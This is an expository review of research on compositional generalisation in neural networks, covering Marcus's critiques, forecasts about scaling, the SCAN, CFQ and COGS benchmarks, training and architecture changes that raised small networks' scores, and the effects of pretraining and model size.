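Marcus (2018) drew broader conclusions about deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. *Deep Learning*, his January 2018 paper, listed ten limits, nine of them under headings that contain the words "thus far". One limit was that deep learning "thus far has no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure". His example was a sentence saying that a teenager "who previously crossed the Atlantic" had "set a record for flying around the world". The main statement is about the record, and the clause about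 the Atlantic only identifies the teenager. Marcus argued that most language models treated such a sentence as a plain string of words and had to rely on substitutes for this structure, such as a word's position. He called these substitutes "ultimately inadequate", a stronger phrase than "thus far".

Marcus also predicted that similar problems were "likely to emerge in other domains, such as planning and motor control", especially in unfamiliar situations. He acknowledged that his evidence was indirect. A system that had learned the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen, and robots generally failed to apply abstract plans in new surroundings. The Breakout failures show that the system had learned something narrow, but not that it failed for lack of hierarchy. Marcus also set no task or score for judging the prediction,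 and it is nearly always easy to find some failure in a new situation.

Marcus connected the SCAN results with his own experiments of the 1990s on the identity function. "As yet there is no general solution within deep learning", he wrote, to the problem of generalising outside the training space. For that reason "more than any other", researchers needed to look elsewhere. He considered two techniques that might have helped:

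- Data augmentation adds altered copies of examples to the training set. He thought it more useful for images than for language.
- Unsupervised learning needs no labelled answers, because a network can, for instance, learn to predict the next frame of a film. He thought it useful but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference".

These remarks are easier to test than the claim about hierarchy because each is about a particular technique. The second remark is relevant to pretraining, which works much like the technique it describes.

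Marcus favoured a hybrid of neural networks, for perception, and symbolic programs, for inference. At first he wrote only that combining the two "may be" the right move. By December, the subtitle of his essay *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), in the magazine Nautilus, was more definite: "We'll need both deep learning and symbol manipulation to build AI." In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he again proposed a hybrid, this time as an alternative to the field's emphasis on ever-larger training sets and more computing power.

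### Baroni and the makers of CFQ and COGS

Baroni was more even-handed when he reviewed the evidence in June 2019. He wrote that critics who held that networks could not learn rules had probably assumed this would make networks poor at language, but he concluded that modern networks were "extremely proficient at language, while indeed not being compositional".

Baroni's evidence of proficiency was an experiment he had done with Kristina Gulordava and other colleagues. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, then tested it on grammatical nonsense, such as a sentence about "the wars on which I should revise your hunt". To be correct, the network had to give "understand" a higher probability than "understands" as the verb that goes with "wars". It was correct 74% of the time in English, compared with 50% for guessing, and did better in the other three languages.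 In Italian it scored 85.5%, compared with 88.4% for people. A later study of the same network found that very few units tracked whether the subject was plural, and that these were strongly connected to others sensitive to sentence structure.

The evidence for the other half of Baroni's conclusion came mostly from networks trained on SCAN alone. He noted that nobody yet knew whether Gulordava's network had anything like a system of rules. He was therefore comparing two kinds of training as much as two abilities.

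He made few predictions. He left open whether making networks more compositional would make them "more adaptive and faster at learning", and whether it would also make them less general. A year earlier, he and Lake had written that systematicity and the need for data were probably linked. He added that networks with a built-in preference for tree structures had not yet proved useful as general language systems.

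Keysers and colleagues, who created CFQ, also made few forecasts. In December 2019 they reported that even their large training set was "not sufficient for these architectures" to do well on their hardest splits, but they did not rule out that more data, or a different kind, would be enough. Their list of promising directions began with pretraining on the questions or the database queries, followed by more varied or specialised architectures.

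Ten months later Kim and Linzen looked at similar failures on COGS and emphasised architecture. Their results suggested that higher accuracy "would require a stronger structural bias" than transformers and LSTMs have, meaning a stronger built-in tendency towards solutions that follow sentence structure. They proposed tree-shaped networks for new structures and, for familiar words in new positions, a network by Jonathan Gordon and colleagues that had solved all of SCAN's tests with new primitives. Its design ensures that swapping two words of the same kind in the command swaps the matching actions in the answer.

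Kim and Linzen had some evidence that making a network larger would not help, since their larger transformer did no better. But they pretrained none of their networks, so the experiment could not show what pretraining would do. Their forecast is still one of the easiest to test, because a high COGS score from an ordinary transformer would count against it. If that transformer had been pretrained, a defender of the forecast could reply that it had learned the structural bias from text, but this would save the forecast only by giving up its comparison between architectures.

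### From GPT-2 to the "wall"

Marcus meanwhile turned to much larger systems. In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. Marcus's essay *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, praised the model's fluency and listed its mistakes. When he described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. He regarded the system as a vast experiment in whether learning from experience is enough without inborn knowledge, and judged that "so far it has failed". He wrote that it was time "to consider investing in different approaches".

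Marcus's essay is often relevant to compositionality but never names it. He came closest when he wrote that current systems could not understand "who did what to whom" in a developing story. His other complaints were about counting, causes, places and medical advice. A system could improve at all of these by learning more facts, so success or failure on them is weak evidence about recombination.

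In the March 2022 Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus again used failures to argue that deep learning might be reaching its limits. In one example, GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, continued a story about adding grape juice to cranberry juice by saying that the drinker was dead. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning", and cited research in which larger models improved less on measures such as truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. The essay does not use the word "compositionality" either, but he did argue that symbols represent the relationships between parts and wholes more precisely than networks do, and that deep learning often has trouble with novelty.

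Two months later, Google introduced Imagen, a system that makes pictures from descriptions. It could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but when the prompt asked for a horse riding an astronaut, all four published attempts failed. Some defenders suggested that the scene was too improbable. Then a Google scientist got the right picture by rewording the request. In *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus reasoned that the system could evidently draw the scene, so the problem must have been that it didn't understand the first wording.

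Marcus called for a system that works out the meaning of a whole from its parts and its syntax, and wrote that "no one yet knows how to build" one. Imagen and similar systems treated a phrase as a string and had no step that derived its structure. He called it "wishful thinking" to expect them to be fully sensitive to syntax. He had no access to Imagen and acknowledged that his analysis could be wrong, though he doubted that it was. That October, Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) tested OpenAI's picture generator more systematically in *DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes*, using eight grammatical phenomena that included passives, word order and negation.

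Marcus has since described the "wall" in two ways. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, published in September, Marcus (2022) wrote that he had meant compositionality, "more than anything else". In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he said that the March essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human intelligence. A network that reliably combined familiar parts would refute the first version of the forecast but not the second.

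### Those who expected scale to be enough

Other researchers expected more data and larger networks to overcome such failures, though they seldom mentioned compositionality. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said of GPT-2 in October 2019: "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." He also said that a machine that could predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. This claim is hard to test because no real system predicts perfectly. Marcus replied that people often fail to predict a word and understand it anyway. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, commented only on current performance when he told Marcus in a debate that December that transformers "work incredibly well". Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, made the strongest prediction in November 2020, when he said that deep learning "is going to be able to do everything".

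The blogger Scott Alexander made a more specific forecast in 2022. When a prompt described several objects, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 often gave a property to the wrong object or put things in the wrong place. Alexander expected such problems "to go away with a few months of future research". He gave his reasons that June in *My Bet*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He had tested a newer version of GPT-3 on nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed when Marcus tried them, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. It scored four and a half out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He expected image generators to improve in the same way within a year or two, with a model that was much bigger "but otherwise basically no different".

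Alexander's forecast extrapolates from a trend and does not depend on a theory of what networks lack. But he did not separate the effect of size from that of other changes to GPT-3, and most of his prompts tested everyday knowledge, which may not improve at the same rate as recombination. He granted that Marcus might still be right about a deeper difference between people and these models.

A reader who goes by Vitor disagreed, writing that truly solving the problem "seems AI-complete to me", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI. Vitor and Alexander agreed on a bet. On 1 June 2025, they would give five prompts to the best picture generator they could access. One asked for a desert scene in which a child rides a llama that has a bell tied to its tail. The generator would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten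 pictures was correct in every detail.

The dispute over the bet's terms began early. In September 2022 Alexander announced, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, that Imagen had passed on three prompts, with robots in place of the people it was not allowed to draw. He later withdrew the claim. Marcus objected that five prompts were too few and ten attempts too generous, and pointed to a larger test called Winoground. It requires a system to match two pictures to two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". People scored about 90%, and none of the models its makers tried did much better than chance. Vitor's prediction was also much stronger than the claim the bet tested. A system could draw the llama once in ten attempts without having truly solved anything, so losing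 the bet would not prove the prediction wrong.

The sceptics' replies to Alexander make the disagreement harder to settle with benchmark scores. *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, also on Astral Codex Ten, quotes Marcus as agreeing that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly. But he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. The psychologist Steven Pinker, asked in effect whether each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the last, answered "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He added that even if they did, it would not show that human language works in the same way. This is Fodor and Pylyshyn's distinction between behaviour and explanation, and no benchmark can refute a forecast about explanation.

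### Which forecasts could be tested

The table sorts the main forecasts by subject. The last column gives the kind of result that would bear on each.

| Forecast | Date | Stated confidence | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The networks tested** | | | |
| Lake and Baroni: current models cannot extract rules | 2018 | "We thus believe" | Study how a successful network works |
| **A class of architectures** | | | |
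| Marcus: deep learning will have similar trouble in planning and motor control | January 2018 | "likely" | No task or score given |
| Kim and Linzen: COGS requires more structural bias than transformers or LSTMs have | October 2020 | results suggest it | An ordinary transformer's score on COGS |
| Marcus: systems like Imagen will not be fully sensitive to syntax | May 2022 | "wishful thinking" to expect it | Reordered captions, but "fully" sets no pass mark |
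| **Larger data and models** | | | |
| Lake and Baroni: models will struggle with new words in larger data sets | 2018 | "preliminary" | Add a word to a large translation data set |
| Marcus: scaling may be near its limits | March 2022 | "may", "perhaps" | Results from larger models, on measures still to be agreed |
| Alexander: better models will soon combine objects correctly | June 2022 | a bet | Five prompts, due 1 June 2025 |
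| Vitor: truly solving this is as hard as human-level AI | June 2022 | "seems", and a bet | The same prompts, though they test less than the claim |
| **The remedy** | | | |
| Lake and Baroni: copying and special embeddings will not help much beyond SCAN | 2018 | "unlikely" | Try them on other tasks |
| Lake and Baroni: learning to learn may produce general rules | 2018 | "might" | Train a network this way |
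| Keysers and colleagues: pretraining is a promising direction | December 2019 | "promising" | Score pretrained networks on CFQ |
| Marcus: AI will need a hybrid with symbols | 2018 onwards | "may", later "we'll need" | Hard to test without an agreed definition of a hybrid |

Only the bet had a deadline, although several of the other predictions named a dataset or technique that anyone could try immediately. Marcus's "thus far" statements describe the state of the field in January 2018, so no later success can make them false. The advice he drew from them, to look outside deep learning for the solution, could still prove wrong.

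### How the qualifications fell away

Lake and Baroni first circulated their paper in 2017 as "Still not systematic after all these years". The 2018 title, *Generalization without Systematicity*, acknowledges that the networks did generalise. Marcus had already quoted the earlier title as a verdict on "contemporary neural nets", although Lake and Baroni had tested only recurrent ones. He did quote their finding that these networks generalise well when test commands resemble training commands. But he also cited "Lake's recent demonstrations" as evidence that convolution was not a general solution, although the SCAN experiments had not included convolutional networks, which Lake and Baroni had left for future work.

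Later summaries were even shorter. Keysers and colleagues cited the SCAN papers, among others, for the statement that state-of-the-art machine learning methods "often fail" to generalise compositionally. This kept the word "often" but extended the claim well beyond recurrent networks. Kim and Linzen wrote that Lake and Baroni had reached the same conclusion as Robert Hadley, who found in a 1994 review that none of the networks he examined was as systematic as people are. That fairly describes the "jump" experiment but leaves out the successes on other commands, which Lake and Baroni had called "an important positive result".

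None of these summaries is a serious distortion, and a paper's introduction is usually too short to repeat another paper's qualifications. But by 2019, Baroni himself summarized the general opinion without qualification: "Neural networks are not thought to be capable of acquiring systematic rules."

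## Small networks that passed after changes to training, 2018–2022

By the time Baroni wrote that sentence in 2019, he had helped raise the best score on the add-jump split from about 1% to 69%, using ordinary translation networks trained from scratch on SCAN. Over the next three years, other researchers raised scores on several benchmarks by changing how they built small networks, how long they trained them or which examples they used. None of these gains depended on pretraining or a very large network.

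### Attention, and a test that favours simple networks

*Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) kept SCAN's commands and the types of recurrent network Lake and Baroni had used, but trained on batches of 32 commands and set aside a tenth of the training examples to decide when to stop training. On the add-jump split, a GRU with attention averaged 12.5% accuracy, compared with 1.2% for the best of Lake and Baroni's networks.

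The new networks also needed fewer training examples that combined "jump" with other words. With one such example, such as "jump around left thrice", the GRU scored 58.2% on the other "jump" commands, compared with 0.1% for a network from the original experiments. With 32 examples, it scored 99.6%. On the "daxy" translation test, which Lake and Baroni had run without attention, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 70.8%. This is evidence against their forecast that translation models would struggle with new words, although the test still had only eight sentences.

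But Bastings and colleagues also argued that a high score on SCAN proves little, because a network can answer many commands by moving through the phrases and counting repetitions, without keeping track of the actions it has already produced. To test this, they cut the connection that feeds each action back into the decoder. Without it, the GRU still scored 100% on the random split, and its accuracy on "turn left" rose from 59.1% to 90.8%.

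They then reversed the task, so that the network reads actions and writes a command, and called it NACS. Four left turns can mean either "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", so the network has to keep track of which command it has begun. On the random split of NACS, the severed GRU scored 51.2% and the intact one 99.8%. A network can therefore do well on SCAN's random and "turn left" splits with a strategy that would fail on most translation tasks. That strategy did not work on the add-jump split, where the severed GRU scored only 0.7%.

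A network may not use a simple strategy even when one would be enough. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) examined an ordinary GRU that had scored 98.5% on the random split. It tested whether the encoder's final state could be rewritten as a sum of tensor products, one for each word and its role, of the kind proposed by Smolensky, who was a member of the team. A second network searched for suitable roles. When the researchers replaced the real state with this network's approximation, the decoder still gave the right answer 94.8% of the time, compared with at most 44% for the six role schemes they devised by hand. The GRU had evidently formed reusable parts that nobody designed, but it had also seen every word in ordinary combinations.

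### Convolution

Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, kept the SCAN splits and the 100,000 training presentations but replaced the recurrent network with an off-the-shelf convolutional one. The convolutional network scored 69.2% on add-jump and 56.7% on "around right"; an LSTM had scored 2.5% on "around right".

They tried about 2,500 combinations of settings and reported the best for each split, much as Lake and Baroni had done. The gain does not depend on picking settings separately for each split, since the combination that did best overall still scored 60.7% on add-jump and 53.3% on "around right". Size is harder to rule out as a factor, because the best convolutional network had about four times as many parameters as the best LSTM, and shallow convolutional networks could not learn even the random split.

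Dessì and Baroni suspected that the width of the window mattered, because a network that processes several neighbouring words together might learn templates such as "X around left". Wider windows tended to help on add-jump, but the network did best on "around right" with the narrowest possible window in the decoder, which they could not explain. Accuracy on the length split was close to 0%, because the network learns a separate vector for each position and never trains the vectors for positions beyond the longest training example.

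### Separating syntax from meaning

In a standard recurrent network with attention, the vector for each word mixes its meaning with information about the words around it. The vector that a network learns for "jump" in isolation may then be of little use in "jump twice". Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, kept the two kinds of information apart. They took the idea from research suggesting that the brain has partly separate systems for syntax and meaning. Their network works in five steps:

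1. **Meaning.** The network multiplies each input word xⱼ by a learned matrix, mⱼ = W xⱼ. The result depends on that word alone.
2. **Syntax.** An LSTM reads the command in both directions. The syntax vector hⱼ joins its forward state just before word j to its backward state just after it, so hⱼ describes the word's surroundings and leaves out the word itself.
3. **Attention.** To write action i, the decoder compares its own state sᵢ with every syntax vector and turns the results into weights that add up to 1: αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢ · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢ · hₖ).
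4. **Action.** The network averages the meaning vectors using these weights, dᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ mⱼ, and chooses the action from dᵢ only.
5. **Update.** The decoder updates its state from the syntax vectors, averaged with the same weights.

From "walk twice", the network has learned to attend to the first word for two steps. In "jump twice", "jump" has the same surroundings as "walk" did, so it gets the same syntax vector and the decoder attends to it in the same way. The matrix W has learned from the one-word command "jump" to map that word to JUMP, so the network outputs JUMP JUMP. The separation is incomplete because "jump" still affects the syntax vectors of its neighbours.

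The add-jump split stayed the same, and the network was not told which words were verbs. Over 25 runs the median score was 91.0%, but the mean was only 78.4%, because most runs were nearly perfect and a few failed badly. When the team also passed the meaning vectors through an LSTM, which let information about neighbouring words back in, the mean fell to 42.3%. Scores varied widely between runs in both versions, but the drop is fairly direct evidence that the separation mattered. The separation did not help on the length split, where the network scored 15.2%.

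Russin and colleagues compared their design to a symbol system, which stores a variable's value separately from the operations on it. A follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept the score but reply that the designers had supplied the crucial structure. That reply is harder to make about the work of other researchers, who changed only the training.

### When to stop training

Kim and Linzen trained their COGS networks with early stopping, a common method meant to end training before a network begins to memorise its examples. Researchers using it test the network at regular intervals on a validation set, which contains examples of the same kinds as the training data but is kept out of training. They stop training when several checks in a row show no improvement.

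On COGS, early stopping ends training too soon. A network quickly gets almost every validation example right, so its validation accuracy has almost no room to improve. Its accuracy on the withheld combinations may still be rising, but validation accuracy doesn't reflect this because the validation set contains none of them.

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, turned off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's code and changed nothing else. The transformer's score on the withheld combinations rose from 35% to 65%. With early stopping on, changing the random seed from 1 to 2 lowered the score to 2.5%.

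Csordás and colleagues' second change was to the relative size of two vectors that a transformer adds together, one for each word and one for its position. They compared three ways of setting it. All three reached 100% on the COGS validation set, so validation accuracy could not show which was best. On the withheld combinations they scored 78%, 62% and 80%, and the highest score came from shrinking the position vectors.

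They also tried relative position encoding, which represents how far apart two words are instead of how far each is from the start. Some versions were Universal Transformers, which can use an operation learned once at every step. The table gives their best average for each test, in per cent.

| Test | Earlier result | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| COGS, withheld combinations | 35 | 81 |
| PCFG SET, unseen pairs of functions | 72 | 96 |
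| PCFG SET, more functions than in training | 50 | 85 |
| CFQ, longer queries than in training | about 66 | 81 |
| CFQ, MCD splits | 19 | 20 |

Much of the improvement on PCFG SET came from longer training. Going through the training data about 237 times instead of 25 raised the two scores to 87% and 65% before any design changes.

The COGS result weakens Kim and Linzen's suggestion that higher accuracy would require a stronger structural bias, since most of the gain came without changing the network. It does not show that the transformer had learned to handle new structures, because its 81% accuracy is below the 86% that a model could reach by filling only the lexical gaps.

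COGS, SCAN and PCFG SET have no validation set of withheld combinations, so Csordás and colleagues studied the effect of their changes on the test set itself. They acknowledged that this risks fitting a network to the test and called for future benchmarks to include a separate, easier set of new combinations. They also warned against judging progress by the loss, a measure of how much probability a network assigns to the correct answer. On CFQ, the loss got worse while accuracy improved, because the network assigned more probability to its remaining wrong answers.

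### A language with more verbs

SCAN does little to make a network treat verbs as a category. In the add-jump split, only "walk", "look" and "run" appear in training in all the positions that "jump" must fill in the test, so a network can fit the training data by learning separately how each of the three behaves with modifiers such as "twice" and "around left". With a hundred such verbs, learning each one separately would be much harder than learning a single pattern for all of them.

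In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022), Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues added new verbs to the training set, such as "swim" and "clap", which follow the same rules as "walk". They removed original examples so that the training set did not grow. "Jump" still appeared once, on its own, and the test set did not change. As the number of verbs increased, both LSTMs and transformers went from near-zero to near-perfect scores. In one experiment with 100 verbs, they withheld ten words at once instead of only "jump", and their best transformer scored 94.5%.

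The training data had to include the verbs in combinations, and the networks did poorly when most verbs had only one composed example each. A transformer did well with only 2,000 examples, less than a fifth of the original number, when they were spread evenly over many verbs. On data sets this small, larger networks tended to do worse on the withheld commands, even though networks of every size did almost perfectly on the random split.

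Patel and colleagues found that the vector for "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs as they added more verbs. This fits what Lake and Baroni had seen in their failed network, but neither finding shows that distance causes failure. Another experiment comes closer to showing this. The team first trained a transformer on a language with 50 verbs and then on the original add-jump data. The network generalised very poorly when they let all its connections change in the second stage, but scored almost perfectly when they froze the encoder and decoder and let only the word vectors and the output layer change. The frozen part must have contained rules general enough to cover "jump", so the second stage only had to attach the new word to them.

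The output symbol also matters. In another test, the team kept SCAN's verbs unchanged but made WALK the correct action for "jump" in both training and testing. "Jump" still appeared only by itself in training, but WALK appeared in many combinations, and a transformer scored almost perfectly. This result supports Lake and Baroni's explanation of why "turn left" was so much easier than "jump".

Given these results, the original failure shows only what standard networks infer from three verbs. Lake and Baroni had read it as a lack of any ability to extract rules. A critic can still object that people manage with few examples. Patel and colleagues acknowledged that the bias they found was weaker than in networks designed for the task.

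### Recombining the training examples

Researchers can also generate new training examples from existing ones without changing the language. *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (Andreas, 2019) proposed a simple rule for this, known as GECA. If two fragments appear in the same context at least once, either may replace the other elsewhere. For example, "She picks the wug up in Fresno" and "She puts the wug down in Tempe" make "picks … up" and "puts … down" interchangeable, so "Pat picks cats up" can become "Pat puts cats down".

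In SCAN, "walk" and "jump" are both complete commands, with WALK and JUMP as their answers, so GECA puts "jump" and JUMP into longer commands that contain "walk" and WALK. Andreas added 395 such examples to the 12,620 in the add-jump training set and left the network, an LSTM with attention, unchanged. Its score on add-jump rose from 0% to 87%. GECA also raised its score on "around right" from 0% to 82%.

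The rule uses no information about which commands are in the test, and many of the new examples were irrelevant or even wrong. Still, about 5% of the add-jump test commands ended up in the training set. Patel and colleagues rightly objected that a network trained on composed "jump" commands no longer faces the original problem. Five per cent of that test is several hundred commands, and Bastings's team had needed only 32 to get a GRU above 99%. In GECA, the hand-written rule first combines the isolated word with others, and the network generalises from those examples. The method is a practical remedy, but it provides little evidence about whether the network could have made the first combinations without the rule.

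### What the length split measured

The length split had a flaw of its own. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that about 80% of the split's test commands contain a phrase such as "walk around left thrice". Each of these phrases takes 24 actions, and training commands take at most 22, so the phrases never occur in training. SCAN has eight of them, one for each of four verbs in each direction, and they appear in 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands.

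A systematic learner could work the phrase out from "around left twice" and "opposite left thrice", which do occur in training, but doing so tests new combinations as much as length. A network that could extend every familiar phrase to any length, and failed only on this template, would score 19.8%. The Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, later scored 19.8% in a comparison by Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, and the relative-position transformers of Csordás's team later scored 20%. The scores do not show which commands these networks got right, but they suggest that the missing template was the main obstacle.

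Training a network to predict where its answer should stop can also lower its score. Newman and colleagues trained some networks without the stop symbol, then cut off every network's answer at the correct length so that only the actions counted. On the original split, an LSTM trained in the usual way scored 18%, and one trained without the stop symbol scored 61%. As only 19.8% of the test avoids the missing template, the second LSTM must have answered correctly about half of the commands that contain it. In the usual LSTM, the internal state stopped changing once the stop symbol became the most likely next output, and forcing the network to continue produced repeated or irrelevant actions.

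A network that never decides when to stop is of little practical use, and leaving out the stop symbol brought no consistent benefit in German-to-English translation. Csordás and colleagues found a more usable solution, which was to let the network decide when to stop but raise the training limit to 26 actions, so that the training set included some examples of the missing template. A Universal Transformer with ordinary position encoding then scored 21%, and one with relative encoding scored 100%. At the original limit of 22, the network with relative encoding still scored only 20%, so its remaining difficulty was the new combination and no longer the length.

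### Which improvements carried over

Lake and Baroni had warned in 2018 that some shortcuts might solve SCAN without helping much elsewhere. Furrer and colleagues put a version of that worry to the test with a network called CGPS, from *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019). Its design is almost identical to the one that separates syntax from meaning, with an addition that makes results more stable from run to run. These are the scores in per cent:

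| Network | SCAN, add-jump | SCAN, MCD | CFQ, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 0.0 | 6.1 | 14.9 |
| Transformer | 1.0 | 0.9 | 17.8 |
| CGPS | 98.8 | 2.0 | 7.1 |

CGPS nearly solved the task it was built for but did worse than both ordinary networks on CFQ. Part of the reason may be that its design assumes every output symbol corresponds to an input word. This is not true of database queries, so Furrer and colleagues had to add extra symbols to the questions. But CGPS also did worse than the LSTM on the MCD split of SCAN, where no such adjustment was needed. The MCD splits require much more than the narrow skill of replacing one word with another.

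CGPS also helped outside SCAN. It raised accuracy on the "daxy" translations from 12.5% to 62.5%, or to 100% if other correct translations count, though that task also consists of putting one new word into familiar patterns. GECA cut errors by up to 16% on a set of questions about United States geography, but its results were largely negative on gSCAN, a version of SCAN in which commands refer to objects on a grid. *Improved Compositional Generalization by Generating Demonstrations for Meta-Learning* (2023) notes that those tests used a recurrent network and may be out of date.

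The charge of tailoring fits the changes made by Csordás's team much less well. Longer training and better-scaled position vectors are not specific to "jump", and they helped on both COGS and PCFG SET. Relative position encoding added almost nothing on COGS but helped with longer queries on CFQ. None of the changes made much difference on CFQ's MCD splits. The number of words a network learns from also matters beyond SCAN. Besides its withheld words, COGS has 80 verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 proper nouns. When Patel and colleagues reduced these numbers but kept the training set the same size, a transformer's accuracy on the withheld words fell.

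Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, tested whether a model that scores better on SCAN also translates real languages better. They gave a transformer two features inspired by convolutional networks: a gate on its attention, and a learned preference for words at certain distances. Its add-jump score rose from 3.4% to 43.0%. Its translations were no better with plentiful German and English data, but improved by 4% to 13% on the standard measure between English and Nepali or Sinhala, where data was scarce. It also did 14% better on French sentences that put familiar nouns and adjectives in an order not seen with those nouns in training. Replacing attention with convolution altogether raised the add-jump score to 25.7% but made German-to-English translations worse.

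## What pretraining and larger size changed

Nearly all the networks that failed on SCAN, CFQ and COGS were small and had no pretraining. In 2020, the results from these networks gave little reason to expect larger ones to do better. Kim and Linzen's larger transformer had done worse on COGS than their smaller one. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found a similar pattern on both SCAN and COGS. Larger networks were harder to train from scratch and less accurate on new combinations. But when he tested pretrained models, the benefit of pretraining became much clearer as the models grew.

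The curves for training data were a little more encouraging. *-CFQ* (2020) tested networks on extended versions of CFQ and found that more training data kept helping, although new combinations remained hard at every training set size. None of these curves showed the effect of pretraining, which mattered more than model size on some tests.

### Pretrained networks on SCAN and CFQ

In July 2020 Furrer and colleagues tested T5, a transformer that Google had pretrained by hiding stretches of English web text and making the network fill them in. T5 comes in five sizes, called Small (60 million parameters), Base, Large, 3B and 11B (11 billion). They fine-tuned each one, which means that they continued its training on SCAN or CFQ and let all its connections change. For comparison, they also trained a Small network from scratch. These are the scores in per cent:

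| Test | Small, from scratch | Small | Base | Large | 3B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, add-jump | 1.4 | 84.1 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 98.3 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 45.7 | 73.0 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 65.1 | 87.9 |
| SCAN, "around right" | 5.3 | 31.8 | 33.2 | 46.8 | 27.4 | 49.2 |
| SCAN, length | 19.4 | 10.9 | 14.4 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| SCAN, MCD | 0.9 | 6.9 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 11.6 | 9.1 |
| CFQ, MCD | 21.4 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 34.8 | 40.2 | 40.9 |

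Pretraining accounted for most of the improvement on add-jump. It raised the smallest network's score from 1.4% to 84.1% with no change in design, and every larger model scored above 98%, about as well as CGPS, the network built for this kind of substitution. Unlike CGPS, the pretrained models also improved on CFQ.

Furrer and colleagues suggested that pretraining mainly helps a network swap similar words, because it places them close together in the network's internal space. Lake and Baroni had found that "jump" was not close to similar words in their failed network. The suggestion also fits the smaller gains on "around right", where the network must replace a whole phrase.

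The order of difficulty changed too. Lake and Baroni's networks had scored far higher on "turn left" than on "jump", whereas all five pretrained models did better on "jump". Ranking the tests by small networks' scores would have given the wrong prediction of which one pretraining would solve first.

On the length split, by contrast, the network trained from scratch did better. It scored 19.4%, close to the 19.8% that a network can reach without producing the template missing from training. The largest pretrained model scored 2.0%, so it also failed on long commands made of familiar phrases. On CFQ, pretraining helped only at lengths that had occurred in training. Furrer and colleagues could not tell whether pretraining harms a network's ability to build longer answers.

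Most of the SCAN results for models larger than Base come from a single run, so differences in accuracy between neighbouring sizes mean little. The overall trends are clearer. With the same model family and adaptation method, accuracy rose with size on CFQ, fell on the length split and was already near its maximum on add-jump.

### Three ways to adapt a model

Fine-tuning is only one way to apply a pretrained model to a task. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, compared it with two others:

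- **Prompt tuning** leaves the model's connections unchanged. Training adjusts only 100 vectors that go in front of every input.
- **In-context learning** involves no training at all. The prompt contains worked examples, called exemplars, followed by the new question.

They used the five T5 models for fine-tuning and prompt tuning. For in-context learning they used PaLM, a Google model trained to predict the next word, with 8, 62 or 540 billion parameters. Two of their datasets, COGS and CFQ, are artificial. GeoQuery contains questions people wrote about United States geography. SMCalFlow-CS contains requests to a calendar assistant, and its hardest test combines two skills, such as creating an event and looking up someone's manager. In the version shown here, the training set has only 32 examples that combine them.

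The table gives percentage accuracy on new combinations, ordered from the smallest model to the largest. The CFQ figures are averages over its three MCD splits.

| Test | Fine-tuning, T5 | Prompt tuning, T5 | In-context learning, PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | 89, 91, 91, 90, 90 | 66, 88, 90, 91, 90 | 32, 45, 59 |
| CFQ, MCD | 28, 32, 39, 39, 37 | 0, 1, 10, 26, 38 | 1, 4, 8 |
| GeoQuery, longer answers | 40, 40, 37, 39, 39 | 32, 31, 34, 40, 42 | 29, 41, 58 |
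| SMCalFlow-CS, two skills | 59, 59, 57, 62, 59 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 24 | 3, 6, 12 |

Fine-tuned models' scores barely changed with size, except on CFQ. Prompt tuning scored lower at small sizes and improved as models grew. In-context learning improved with each increase in size, but on three of these four tests the 540-billion-parameter model still scored below a fine-tuned model with 60 million parameters. On the fourth, GeoQuery's length test, it beat every fine-tuned model, including a PaLM with 62 billion parameters (44%).

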